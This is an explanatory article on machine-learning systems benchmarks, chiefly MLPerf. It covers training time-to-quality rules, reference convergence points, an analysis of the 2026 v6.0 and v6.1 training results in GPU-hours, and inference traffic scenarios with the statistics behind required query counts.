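# Resource-aware benchmarks for machine-learning systems

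## What a machine-learning systems benchmark measures

A machine-learning systems benchmark is a standardized test of how quickly a computer system trains or runs a machine-learning model, and sometimes of how much energy or money it uses. The organizers set the work every entrant must do and the quality the result must reach, then publish the time or other resources each entrant needed. The better-known AI benchmarks are sets of exam questions or programming problems that measure the percentage of correct answers, usually without reporting the time, energy or money used to produce them. Most of the widely used systems benchmarks belong to the MLPerf family, which a group of companies and universities started in 2018.

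### Basic terms

Nearly all of these tests run neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means searching for weights that make its outputs useful. *TBD* (Zhu, Akrout and colleagues, 2018) describes training as a loop. The computer passes a small random batch of examples through the network, a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, and a backward pass through the layers calculates how to adjust each weight. Then the computer takes the next batch. One complete pass through the training data is an epoch, and a training run may take dozens of epochs. Inference means using the trained network on new inputs. It needs only the forward pass through the network, and the weights don't change.

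Training and inference use a machine's resources differently. During training, the computer has to keep each layer's intermediate outputs in memory until the backward pass needs them. Zhu and colleagues found that these outputs filled 70 to 90% of the memory in every model they tested, while in inference the weights took up most of it. The percentages are dated because the models were from 2018, but training still requires storing outputs for the backward pass. The usual measure of training speed is throughput, the work completed per second, because nobody is waiting for the result of a particular training example. In inference somebody often is waiting, so latency, the time from a request to its answer, also matters.

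Raising throughput can increase latency. Suppose a machine answers a single request in 10 milliseconds but can process a batch of 32 together in 80. Batching raises its throughput from 100 requests a second to 400, but every user waits at least eight times as long. Average latency can also mislead. If 95 requests out of 100 take 0.2 seconds and the other five take 4 seconds, the average is 0.39 seconds, which matches neither group. Tail latency is the time within which a stated share of requests finish. For 99% of requests in this example, it is 4 seconds. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, which describes a newer suite for generative models served over a network, also criticizes averages, because real traffic has a long tail of slow queries and latency rises sharply as a system approaches full load.

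A benchmark times the whole system under test, which is the combination of hardware, software and model, rather than a chip alone. The workload is the model, data and pattern of requests or training steps that every system must run. A speed claim needs to specify both the system and the workload, as results from Zhu and colleagues show. They trained translation models on a graphics processor with 8 GB of memory, using two software frameworks. The TensorFlow version processed 365 samples a second and the MXNet version 229, because TensorFlow used little enough memory to fit batches of 128, while MXNet could fit only 64. On image classification, with the same chip, MXNet was generally faster.

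A task score, such as the share of questions answered correctly, measures how well a model does a task, regardless of the resources it uses. A quality target is the accuracy or loss that a run must reach for its speed to count. In the first round of MLPerf's training benchmark, the target for image classification was 74.9% of validation images labeled correctly at the first guess (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019, *MLPerf Training Benchmark*). Runs that fell short of the target did not count, and exceeding it brought no benefit.

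### Three questions and three rankings

How good a model is, how fast a system runs a given model, and what a given quality costs are separate questions that are easily confused. To illustrate the difference, suppose a company wants software to sort incoming customer e-mails by department. Three suppliers each rent out a machine with their own model installed, and the company also runs one common model on all three machines.

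| | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mails sorted correctly by the supplier's own model | 95% | 92% | 91% |
| Throughput on the common model, per second | 1,000 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Throughput on the supplier's own model, per second | 200 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Rent per hour | $18 | $36 | $9 |
| Cost of sorting a million e-mails with the supplier's own model | $25 | $10 | $5 |

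Supplier A has the most accurate model. Supplier B has the fastest machine, with twice the speed of A's when all the machines run the same model. But if 90% accuracy is good enough, the company should rent from C, whose price per million e-mails (hourly rent divided by e-mails sorted per hour) is half of B's and a fifth of A's. If the company needs 94%, only A qualifies, regardless of price.

The cost ranking also depends on which costs the company counts, so readers of a cost figure should want to know what it leaves out. Per million e-mails, A misdirects 50,000 and C misdirects 90,000, but A's machine costs $20 more to run than C's. If each misdirected e-mail costs the company more than a twentieth of a cent in staff time, which is very little, A is cheaper than C and the whole ranking reverses to A, B, C.

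A table of task scores answers the first question. The second requires a controlled test in which every system runs an equivalent model, the kind of test at the core of MLPerf. The third requires measuring quality and resource use on the same runs, with a free choice of model. Benchmarks have been slower to provide this.

### Benchmarks before MLPerf

Standard speed tests are much older than the current interest in AI. LINPACK times the solution of a large system of linear equations and is the basis of the Top500 list of supercomputers. A consortium of computing companies introduced SPEC in 1988 as a suite of whole programs for comparing general-purpose processors, and the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) did similar work for databases. MLPerf's founders looked to SPEC in particular as a model, and in MLPerf's *Press Releases* (2019) they credit SPEC with helping to raise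 processor performance by a factor of 1.6 a year for 15 years. Chip manufacturing was also improving rapidly over that period, so it is hard to know how much of the gain was due to SPEC.

None of these tests had to account for results that were faster but slightly worse. Mattson and colleagues point out that conventional computing tends to allow one correct solution, whereas training is approximate and partly random and can produce many equally good models. A shortcut in the arithmetic may speed up every step but leave the final model a little less accurate, and the drop in accuracy may not show until late in the run.

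DeepBench, an early deep-learning benchmark that Baidu released in September 2016, times the basic operations inside neural networks, such as matrix multiplication, on different hardware. Narang and Diamos (2017) state in *An update to DeepBench with a focus on deep learning inference* that it does not measure software frameworks or the time to train an entire model. Testing single operations takes little computation and allows a direct comparison of hardware, but it does not measure data preparation, the movement of data through memory from one layer to the next, or any effect of low-precision arithmetic on the finished model.

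*Fathom*, a benchmark from Harvard, measures whole models. Adolf, Rama and colleagues (2016) surveyed 16 recent papers on deep-learning hardware and found that nearly half evaluated the same image-recognition network. In response, they assembled eight varied models, including a translator, a speech recognizer and an Atari player, and studied where the computing time went. They deliberately left out the processing of data before and after the model. Where the original data were private, they used substitutes. For example, they trained Baidu's speech model on a smaller public collection of recordings.

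Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, TBD, measured only training, using eight models from six application areas. They first trained the models to the accuracy reported in earlier papers to check that the code was sound. They then sampled between 50 and 1,000 steps, after the speed had settled, and recorded throughput, memory use and how busy the processors were. Sampling saves days or weeks of computing and works well for finding bottlenecks, since nearly every step repeats the same computation. Mattson and colleagues fault Fathom for measuring throughput without accounting for accuracy. That criticism seems a little harsh if applied to TBD, which did check accuracy, though separately from the timing. A change that sped up each step but harmed the final model would still have improved TBD's throughput figures.

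Changes that raise throughput but hinder convergence are common. If a change raises throughput by 20% but the model then needs 30% more passes over the data, training takes about 8% longer. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) gives several examples of such changes. Larger batches use the hardware better but can slow or prevent the model's progress toward its final accuracy. Sixteen-bit arithmetic, applied naively, stops a model from converging, though loss scaling corrects this. Eight-bit arithmetic generally failed with the methods of the time.

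DAWNBench, the Stanford contest that these researchers ran from November 2017 to April 2018, therefore timed the whole job, up to a fixed accuracy on data held out from training. For the main image task the target was 93%, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses. The contest had four measures:

- the time to train to the target
- the dollar cost of that training, for entries run on public cloud hardware
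- the average latency of inference on a single item
- the average cost of inference

Entrants could choose almost everything else, including the model. Google, Intel, fast.ai and others reached the image target in under 30 minutes during the contest, and later entries took less than three minutes.

The freedom that produced those gains also made them hard to attribute. For example, progressive resizing, a popular technique that starts training on small images and moves to larger ones, makes any machine look faster. According to *GenAI for Systems* (2026), a survey, the variety of models and techniques made it harder to compare hardware directly. DAWNBench showed what a complete recipe achieved in time and money, but not how much of that was due to the chip. It also covered only image classification and question answering. According to *Bosch Deep Learning Hardware Benchmark* (2020), its organizers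 eventually stopped taking new entries in favor of MLPerf.

### MLPerf and MLCommons

MLPerf began in early 2018, when researchers from industry and universities who had published on machine-learning benchmarks met to discuss a common standard. "Everyone had doubts," three of Google's participants recall in the company's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020). The group announced the benchmark on 2 May 2018, with backing from companies including AMD, Baidu, Google and Intel and from universities including Harvard, Stanford and Toronto. The MLPerf training paper criticizes the earlier projects DeepBench, Fathom, TBD and DAWNBench, and its co-authors include at least one person from each.

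MLPerf's founders acknowledged borrowing from four earlier projects. They took the use of a suite of programs from SPEC, the coverage of software in production use from DeepBench, the measure of time to a target accuracy from DAWNBench, and the split into two divisions from SORT, a data-sorting contest. Entries in the closed division must use a model and procedure equivalent to those in the benchmark's unoptimized reference implementation, so that systems can be compared. Entries in the open division may change the model or the method to show new ideas.

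Mattson and colleagues set out five goals for the effort:

- fair comparison of competing systems, with room left for innovation
- faster progress in machine learning through fair and useful measurement
- reproducible results
- usefulness to both companies and researchers
- a cost of taking part low enough for everyone

Some of MLPerf's goals conflict. The first goal itself contains a conflict, so MLPerf has two divisions, but the early rounds focused almost entirely on comparison. The open division had no entries until the second training round, in July 2019, and even that first entry used the standard model. Progress toward the goal of low cost was also slow at first. MLPerf had more than 40 supporting companies by the second round, but only five organizations submitted results, up from three in the first.

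MLPerf's training benchmark also left out the dollar cost of training, which DAWNBench had reported. It gave the time to train and the number of processors instead. Mattson and colleagues explain that no single measure of cost or power could cover rented cloud machines, purchased machines and prototypes. They devised a rough index of size for cloud systems, which tracked prices closely at three large providers, but reporting it was optional. They also declined to combine the tasks into one overall score, because no weighting would suit every user and many entrants skip some tasks. The benchmark is therefore a good measure of how fast a system trains a given model, but it only partly shows what the trained model costs.

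A separate benchmark for inference followed in June 2019, with several prescribed patterns of requests. On 3 December 2020 the organizers founded MLCommons, a nonprofit engineering consortium, to run the benchmarks and build public data sets and shared tools. Google reports that MLPerf had collected more than 2,000 results by then.

The MLPerf family has since grown well beyond data centers. MLCommons' home page, *Better AI for Everyone*, lists MLPerf suites for training, for training on high-performance computing systems, and for inference in data centers, on edge devices, on phones and on very small "tiny" devices. It also lists suites for personal computers (Client), vehicles (Automotive), storage systems and network services (Endpoints), along with two other benchmarks: AlgoPerf, which compares training algorithms, and AILuminate, which concerns safety rather than speed.

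The latest training results, version 6.1, came out on 16 November 2026 with a set of Endpoints results. Google (2026) published ten results, on its own chips and on NVIDIA's. The round covered language models, image generation, recommendation and reinforcement learning after a model's initial training. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's platform was the only one with results on every training benchmark. A buyer can therefore compare it with a rival only on the workloads the rival chose to enter.

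## Timed training to a quality target

The time a system needs to train a model depends on how many examples the model must process before it is good enough, and on how many examples the system processes each second:

time to train = epochs needed × examples per epoch ÷ throughput

A throughput test measures only the last of these, so it misses any increase in the number of epochs.

### Why higher throughput can fail to save time

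The usual cause is the size of the minibatch, the group of examples a system processes between weight adjustments. A large cluster needs a large minibatch because each chip processes a share of it, and a chip with a tiny share spends much of its time waiting. But a larger minibatch means fewer adjustments per epoch, and beyond a certain size, each adjustment doesn't improve enough to make up for that.

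Mattson and colleagues report that ResNet-50, the image-classification network in MLPerf's first training round (v0.5), took about 64 epochs to reach the target accuracy with a minibatch of 4K, or about 4,000 images. With 16K it could take more than 80, which they put at 30% more computation. An epoch is 1.28 million images, so the total rises from about 82 million images to at least 102 million. A machine that processes 10,000 images a second with the smaller minibatch finishes in 2 hours and 17 minutes. With the larger one, it has to process 12,500 a second to finish in the same time. At 12,000 a second, its throughput is 20% higher, but the job takes almost six minutes longer.

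Large minibatches can still shorten training because they let more chips work together. If four times as many chips process images 3.2 times as fast, training finishes about 2.6 times as fast after allowing for the additional epochs, but uses about 1.6 times as many chip-hours.

Mattson and colleagues report that accuracy lost to low-precision arithmetic may not show for tens of epochs, and that some number formats never match the accuracy of full precision. MLPerf therefore measures time to train, the wall-clock time from when the system first accesses the data until the model reaches the quality target.

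### What the clock includes

The clock starts when the system touches any training or validation data, and it stops when the model reaches the target on the validation data. Loading the data and checking the model's accuracy along the way both count. The rules in the 2019 paper exclude some preparation:

- starting up the system, including diagnostics on each machine, because the time depends on the cluster's administrators and on how busy it is
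- up to 20 minutes of creating the model, when some software compiles the network into a faster form
- reformatting the data once for use in many training runs, such as converting image files into a database

MLPerf leaves up to 20 minutes of compilation out of the measured time. It uses public data sets, which are usually much smaller than those in industry, so a large cluster can finish some tests in minutes. If compilation were counted in full, it would take up a much bigger share of the time than it does in a long commercial run. The limit discourages entrants from using compilers too slow for practical work. Entrants also may not shift work from training into the reformatting stage, for instance by cropping every image in several ways beforehand.

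These exclusions matter more as systems get faster. The fastest fine-tuning result of June 2026 took 0.4 minutes. Under the 2019 allowance, untimed compilation could last 50 times as long as that run. Compilation time hardly matters to a company whose training takes weeks, but a company that runs many short fine-tuning jobs could spend most of its waiting time on work that the benchmark doesn't time.

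### Repeated runs

The same program on the same machine can need a different number of epochs each time, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. Fixing the random seed doesn't always prevent this, because rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order in which the chips add the numbers, and some software picks its algorithms by timing them at the start. MiniGo, a v0.5 test that trained a model to play Go, varied considerably even with the same seed.

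The original rules required five runs for vision tasks and ten for all others. Mattson and colleagues chose these numbers so that 90% of entries from the same system would fall within 5% of each other for vision tasks and 10% for other tasks. The result is the average of the runs left after dropping the fastest and slowest. If five runs take 20, 21, 21, 22 and 30 minutes, the ordinary average is 22.8 minutes, but the MLPerf result is 21.3 minutes.

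MLCommons now sets the number of runs separately for each workload. Dell Technologies lists the minimums for version 3.0, which ranged from 40 runs for medical image segmentation to three for the large language model. Dropping the fastest and slowest of three runs leaves only the median. That is safer than letting an entrant choose a single run, but it gives little idea of how much training times vary. The minimum for the language model is presumably low because each run occupies a large cluster, which is expensive.

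MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* estimates that averaged results still vary by very roughly plus or minus 2.5% for imaging tests and 5% for the others. A 3% difference between two language-model results is therefore no reason to prefer one system. In slides on the lessons of the first rounds, Mattson (2020) adds that time to train varies more with large batches. The biggest systems use the largest batches, so the record times are probably among the noisier results.

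### Choosing the quality target

A low target would reduce the computation needed for the benchmark but make the results less reliable. When Mattson and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 reference five times with different seeds, accuracy fluctuated much more in the first 30 epochs than later. A system could cross a low threshold early by luck, and any damage from low-precision arithmetic might not have appeared yet. They therefore set the targets near the best quality known for each model. Some were slightly lower than published results, so that all the software frameworks could reach them consistently.

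Tests of language-model pretraining no longer follow this principle, because training the largest models to their final quality would cost far too much. The target for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, is a log perplexity of 5.6. Log perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A value of 5.6 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 270 equally likely tokens. The target in MLPerf's earlier GPT-3 test was 2.69, equivalent to about 15 tokens.

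The smaller Llama 3.1 8B test starts from random weights. AMD says it represents an early part of training, when the model improves quickly before slowing down. In its announcement of the v6.0 results, MLCommons (2026) calls its GPT-OSS 20B test a "representative sliver of end-to-end training".

Timing a small part of a training run is a reasonable way to measure speed, because each step takes about as long as the next. It is a weaker test of whether shortcuts such as low-precision arithmetic harm the model. Entrants in v6.0 used several different recipes for 4-bit arithmetic, and MLCommons argues that its accuracy threshold lets readers see which perform best. But MLPerf's founders argued that the harm from low precision may appear only late in training, and these tests end early. A fast 4-bit result is therefore good evidence about speed but only limited evidence that a full pretraining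 run would produce an equally good model.

### What entrants may change

MLPerf lets entrants in the closed division rewrite the reference implementation, because different chips need different software. The model and the training operations must stay mathematically equivalent to the reference.

Equivalent training is hard to achieve across frameworks because they can implement the same method differently. Many training methods use momentum, which adjusts the weights using a running total of recent corrections instead of only the latest one. Caffe multiplies each correction by the learning rate (the size of the step) before adding it to the total. PyTorch and TensorFlow keep the total unscaled and multiply it by the learning rate when they adjust the weights. Both versions give the same result while the learning rate is constant. If the rate drops to a tenth, PyTorch and TensorFlow apply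 the new rate to the whole total, while Caffe's total still includes older corrections scaled by the old rate. Mattson and colleagues say that the difference is often tiny but can hinder convergence with large minibatches.

Entrants also need some freedom over hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training. A system with eight chips and one with 8,000 cannot sensibly use the same minibatch size, and a new minibatch size usually requires a new learning rate. Beyond these, the rules allow only a few changes for each workload. For Llama 3.1 8B, according to AMD, entrants may tune the batch size, the learning rate and the number of samples in the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises. According to Kanter, the head of MLPerf at MLCommons, entrants may change the number format and padding, among other things, but must keep the number of layers and the random order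 of the data the same.

Without limits, the benchmark would favor companies that could afford the most trial runs. MLPerf further reduces that advantage by letting entrants borrow hyperparameters. During the review after submission, an entrant may adopt a competitor's settings and submit a new result, provided it changes nothing else in its hardware or software. MLPerf's submission rules require entrants to declare any borrowing in the third week after the deadline. Several entries improved this way in the first two rounds. Borrowed settings worked across ordinary processors, graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPU chips, usually between systems of similar size.

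### Reference convergence points

An entry can follow these rules and still reach the target in fewer epochs than the reference implementation. This may be due to chance or to an unnoticed difference between its code and the reference. MLPerf therefore uses reference convergence points, which record how many epochs the reference needs with particular hyperparameters. These points are due 12 weeks before the submission deadline. A program then compares each entry's convergence with the reference.

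If an entry converges in fewer epochs than the reference did with the same hyperparameters, MLCommons scales its time up to the expected number of epochs. Suppose the reference needs ten epochs and an entry reaches the target after eight, in 16 minutes. Each epoch took two minutes, so the adjusted result is 20 minutes. A competitor that needed all ten epochs and finished in 19 minutes would rank ahead, even though its run took longer.

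This adjustment, which the 2019 paper does not mention, changes what the closed division measures. An entry gets credit for processing each epoch faster, but not for needing fewer epochs than the reference. The result is therefore closer to a throughput measurement, although the entrant must still train the model to the target. MLCommons describes no matching adjustment for entries that converge too slowly, so if a change raises throughput but slows convergence, the extra epochs still count toward the entry's time.

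### Divisions and availability

In 2019, open-division entries could change the model and the training method but still had to use the same data and quality measure as the reference. (Contests between training algorithms need another arrangement, in which every algorithm runs on identical hardware.)

The changes allowed in the open division can greatly reduce training time. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion*, a collection of statements by the entrants, HPE reports training Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of NVIDIA processors, initially in 475 minutes. Cutting the number of warm-up steps to 150 reduced the time to 158 minutes, and reducing the batch size as well brought it to 50. This nearly tenfold speedup came from settings alone and was far larger than any gain between chip generations in the latest rounds. The result is very useful to someone training on one rack,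 but it would be misleading to compare it with another company's closed-division time to judge the hardware.

The closed division's rules may also have loosened. A 2024 version of MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* required the same model and optimizer (the method for adjusting the weights based on errors) as the reference. The current summary mentions only the model, but this could be a shorter description of the same requirement, since MLCommons treats the full rules as official.

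Every result also carries an availability category:

- Available systems contain only components that customers can buy, or rent in the cloud.
- Preview systems are not yet available, but must qualify as available in the next round.
- Research, development or internal systems contain experimental hardware or software, or components that a company keeps for its own use.

In 2019, preview systems had to become available within 60 days or by the next submission cycle, whichever was later, and the last category was called "research". The research category also covered clusters of ordinary commercial parts that were larger than customers could normally obtain. According to the 2024 summary, MLCommons would mark a preview result invalid if the system was not resubmitted as available. A buyer who needs a machine this year should filter by availability category before looking at times.

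### Early gains

MLPerf's first two rounds, v0.5 and v0.6, were six months apart and used the same underlying hardware. Among systems with 16 chips, the best results improved by an average factor of 1.3, even though MLPerf had raised several quality targets. The accuracy target for ResNet-50, for example, rose from 74.9% to 75.9%.

The fastest results overall came from much larger systems than before. Mattson and colleagues report that the number of chips rose by an average factor of 5.5, although a caption in their paper gives 5.5 as the maximum. Part of the progress came from new rules, including permission to use LARS, an optimizer suited to very large batches of images. The 16-chip comparison is better evidence of more efficient software because the system size stays constant.

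By version 5.0, MLCommons had retired all seven of the original workloads.

### Versions 6.0 and 6.1

MLCommons published the v6.0 results on 16 June 2026. In this round, 24 organizations submitted results for 95 systems, which used 13 types of accelerator (the chips that do most of the training computation). About 60% of the systems consisted of several linked machines.

Both new workloads were mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few specialized parts of the network. DeepSeek-V3, which became the largest model in the suite, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. GPT-OSS 20B has 21 billion weights and uses 3.6 billion per token, so organizations can train it on a single machine with eight GPUs.

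NVIDIA lists the fastest result on each workload, all achieved on its own chips. GB200 and GB300 are successive versions of its Blackwell systems. The last column is the number of GPUs multiplied by the time in hours.

| v6.0 workload | System | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | GB300 | 512 | 7.43 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB200 | 8,192 | 7.07 | 965 |
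| Llama 3.1 8B | GB200 | 1,024 | 4.46 | 76 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | GB300 | 512 | 0.40 | 3.4 |
| FLUX.1, image generation | GB300 | 512 | 17.1 | 146 |
| DLRM-dcnv2, recommendation | GB300 | 64 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

Two entries trained DeepSeek-V3 on 8,192 GPUs. According to statements collected by MLCommons, the cloud company CoreWeave set the record time of 2.02 minutes on GB300 systems, while the other entry, from NVIDIA, used GB200.

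Version 6.1, in November, also had seven workloads. It dropped Llama 3.1 405B, replaced the recommendation model with a newer one, and added a test of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own output. The test uses Qwen3.5 397B and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

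Unlike the pretraining tests, this test requires the system to generate text as well as learn from it, so a cluster that trains quickly but generates slowly would do badly. MiniGo also generated its own training data, by playing games against itself, but MLCommons dropped it after version 2.1. According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's (2026) page about the round, the company's best time on the new test was 10.44 minutes with 1,024 GPUs.

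NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin system had the fastest time on six of the seven workloads. Compared with GB300 on the same number of GPUs, it was twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the other six. All these gains exceed the benchmark's usual variation. However, Rojas (2026) cautions in *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks* that NVIDIA's engineers and their cloud partners had tuned these runs carefully, and an ordinary customer may not see the same improvement.

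The exception was DeepSeek-V3, where the older GB300 produced the fastest time because NVIDIA ran it on 10,240 GPUs. NVIDIA's announcement gives the size of that cluster but not its time. For 1,024 GPUs, the page's summary lists times of 4.14 minutes on Vera Rubin and 8.03 minutes on GB300.

### How much of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining the test covers

The benchmark covers only a small part of a full pretraining run. MLCommons does not give this share in its announcement, but the published speeds allow a rough estimate. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 software processed 6,338 tokens per second on each GPU when training DeepSeek-V3. At that rate, 1,024 GPUs would process about 3 billion tokens in 8.03 minutes, and 8,192 GPUs about 6 billion in 2.02 minutes. DeepSeek pretrained the original model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the test covers roughly 0.02 to 0.04% of a full run.

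NVIDIA's claim that its customers can compress "multi-month training cycles into a matter of minutes or hours" does not follow from these results. Even if 8,192 GPUs maintained the same speed without interruption, processing 14.8 trillion tokens would take more than three days.

### Record times and GPU-hours

A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. CoreWeave's record run took 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, or about 276 GPU-hours. Koparkar reports that 256 Vera Rubin GPUs trained the same model to the target in 16 minutes, or about 68 GPU-hours. The record run was about eight times as fast and used about four times as many GPU-hours.

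| DeepSeek-V3 result | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, v6.0 | 2,048 | 5.54 | 189 |
| GB300, v6.0 | 4,096 | 3.09 | 211 |
| GB300, v6.0 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |
| GB300, v6.1 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
| Vera Rubin, v6.1 | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |
| Vera Rubin, v6.1 | 256 | 16 | 68 |

About half of that fourfold difference comes from the newer chip, since Vera Rubin needs 71 GPU-hours and GB300 needs 137 on a cluster of the same size. Most of the rest comes from the size of the record cluster. Better software probably contributed too, because the GB300 results come from two rounds five months apart. NVIDIA had raised GB300's speed on this model by 27% in the three months before v6.0 without changing the hardware.

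CoreWeave describes its scaling from 2,048 to 8,192 GPUs as "near-linear", which seems generous. The first doubling made training 1.79 times as fast, and the second only 1.53 times, so four times the GPUs gave about 69% of the ideal speedup. Vera Rubin reached about 97% going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, but those clusters are much smaller, and scaling usually gets harder as the number of chips grows.

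Smaller models show a steeper trade-off between training time and GPU-hours. Lambda, another cloud company, trained GPT-OSS 20B on eight GPUs in 96.46 minutes, or about 13 GPU-hours. CoreWeave took 26.98 minutes with 64 GPUs of the same type, or about 29 GPU-hours. The record of 7.43 minutes took 63 GPU-hours on newer chips, about five times as many as Lambda's run.

Comparing only the record times can make progress look like decline. In version 5.1, NVIDIA set the record for training the image generator FLUX.1 at 12.5 minutes, using 1,152 GPUs for a total of 240 GPU-hours. The best time in version 6.0 was longer, at 17.1 minutes, but that run used only 512 GPUs, for a total of 146 GPU-hours.

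GPU-hours alone don't determine the cost of training, because they leave out untimed preparation, repeated runs and the experiments needed to find good settings, and because an hour on one chip may cost far more than an hour on another. But a buyer can use them to work out how much more to pay for a faster chip. With 1,024 GPUs each, Vera Rubin finishes the DeepSeek-V3 test 1.94 times as fast as GB300, so it is cheaper for this workload if its hourly rent is less than 1.94 times as high. Teams that need results sooner might reasonably pay more than that.

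## Inference under simulated request traffic

One measured time can describe a training job, but the speed of a system running a trained model depends partly on when people or devices send requests. A server that labels 1,000 photographs a second when all of them are already in memory might label only half as many when users send them one by one and expect quick answers. MLPerf Inference therefore tests systems with several patterns of simulated traffic, which represent different uses.

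### The load generator

Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, divide the test between the organizers and the entrant. The organizers provide the data set, a script that checks accuracy, and the load generator (LoadGen), a program that sends requests and times the answers. Entrants must use all three unchanged. They build the system under test, and have wide freedom in how they do it. A timed run has four steps:

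1. LoadGen tells the system to load data samples into memory. The entrant may also compile the model and convert the samples to a convenient format at this stage, and none of this counts toward the result.
2. The system signals that it is ready.
3. LoadGen sends queries, each containing one or more samples, and records when the answers return.
4. LoadGen calculates the latency and throughput and checks whether the run met the rules.

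MLPerf measures accuracy in a separate run, in which LoadGen goes through the entire data set and logs every answer for the script to score. During the timed run, LoadGen picks samples at random and normally discards the answers, because logging them would slow the system down. An entrant could in principle sacrifice accuracy for speed in the timed run only, so MLPerf has compliance tests that log some answers during timed runs.

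Because LoadGen is separate from the entrants' code, every system receives the same pattern of requests and is timed in the same way. The organizers can also add a new pattern without asking every entrant to rewrite its software.

Leaving the first step, data preparation, untimed makes the test less realistic. Reddi and colleagues allowed this because they could find no neutral way to time it. A device with a built-in camera can deliver images to memory in the ideal format, while a website receives compressed files and has to decode them. MLPerf's result therefore covers nearly all of the camera device's work but omits the website's decoding. As Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) points out, the speed of a commercial cloud service also depends on its queues and rate limits, as well as on the underlying machine.

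### Four patterns of requests

The designers surveyed MLPerf's members, both vendors and customers, and chose four scenarios. The table lists the rules for the first round, in October 2019.

| Scenario | How requests arrive | Reported result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | One sample at a time, each sent after the previous answer | Latency that 90% of answers stay within | Speech transcription on a phone |
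| Multistream | A group of samples at a fixed interval | Largest group the system can keep up with | Several cameras on a car |
| Server | One sample at a time, at random moments | Highest average rate at which enough answers meet a latency limit | Translation website |
| Offline | All samples at once | Samples per second | Sorting a photo library |

In the single-stream scenario there was never a queue, so extra processors helped only if they could share the work on one sample. In the multistream scenario, a new group of samples arrived every 50 to 100 milliseconds, depending on the task. A system still busy with the previous group had to skip an interval, and no more than 1% of groups were allowed to cause a skip. In the offline scenario, at least 24,576 samples arrived in a single query and the system could process them in any order, which is the best case for throughput.

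Throughput in a recent video-generation test differed nearly threefold between scenarios. NVIDIA lists results for the model Wan2.2 on 72 of its GB200 processors. In the single-stream scenario, the system worked on one video at a time and finished each in 5.73 seconds, or about 0.17 videos per second. In the offline scenario, with all the requests available at once, it produced 0.496 videos per second. The offline figure is more useful to a studio that renders clips overnight, and the single-stream figure is more useful to a service whose users wait for each clip.

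Entrants choose which scenarios to run and have favored the easier ones. Of the 166 closed-division results in the first round, 67 were for the offline scenario and 51 for single-stream, but only 33 were for server and 15 for multistream. Operators of online services therefore had about half as many relevant results as people running batch jobs.

### Random arrivals and latency-bounded throughput

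The server scenario uses a Poisson process, the standard model of requests from many people who act independently. The average rate is constant, but each request arrives at a random time. If 100 requests arrive per second, a 10-millisecond window contains one on average. About 37% of such windows contain none, 37% contain one, 18% contain two, and 8% contain three or more.

Irregular arrivals create queues even when a machine has capacity to spare. Suppose a machine handles one request at a time and takes exactly 10 milliseconds for each. If requests came at even intervals, it could serve 100 a second and none would wait. With Poisson arrivals, queueing theory gives an average wait of 5 milliseconds at 50 requests a second and 45 milliseconds at 90. At 100 a second, the queue grows without limit.

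A maximum throughput figure is of little use to an online service without a limit on waiting time. MLPerf reports latency-bounded throughput, the highest average request rate at which a required share of responses meets the latency limit. In 2019 that share was 99% for vision tasks and 97% for translation. The limit was 15 milliseconds for ResNet-50 and 250 milliseconds for translation. Reddi and colleagues based these limits on estimates of how much of a user's total wait could go to inference, and on what systems could achieve.

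The limit also restricts batching. Suppose requests arrive at 1,000 a second and the limit is 15 milliseconds. The first request in a batch of 32 would wait about 31 milliseconds for the rest to arrive, which already exceeds the limit. With a batch of eight, it would wait about 7 milliseconds, leaving about 8 for the computation. In the offline scenario, the system can use whatever batch size is fastest.

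Poisson arrivals are much more realistic than a steady stream, but real traffic also rises and falls during the day and surges after events. The designers mentioned that later versions might include a "burst" mode. Until a test includes surges, operators need to add spare capacity to what they calculate from the server result, or base the calculation on the busiest minute of the day instead of the daily average.

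### How many queries the result needs

A latency limit for 99% of requests depends on the slowest 1%, so a short run could pass or fail by luck. Reddi and colleagues calculated the necessary number of queries with the formula that pollsters use for the size of an opinion poll:

margin = (1 − p) ÷ 20

queries = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

Here p is the share of answers that must meet the limit, and the margin is the acceptable error in measuring that share. The designers set the margin at one-twentieth of the share of answers allowed to exceed the limit. The value of z depends on the desired confidence level and is about 2.576 for 99% confidence.

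For the 99th percentile, p is 0.99 and the margin is 0.01 ÷ 20 = 0.0005. Then p × (1 − p) is 0.0099, and dividing by the square of the margin gives 39,600. Multiplying by z², which is about 6.635, gives 262,742 queries. MLPerf rounds this up to the next multiple of 8,192, so it requires 270,336 queries.

Stricter percentiles require many more queries. The 90th percentile needs 23,886 queries before rounding, and the 99th needs about 11 times as many. By the same formula, the 99.9th would need about 2.65 million.

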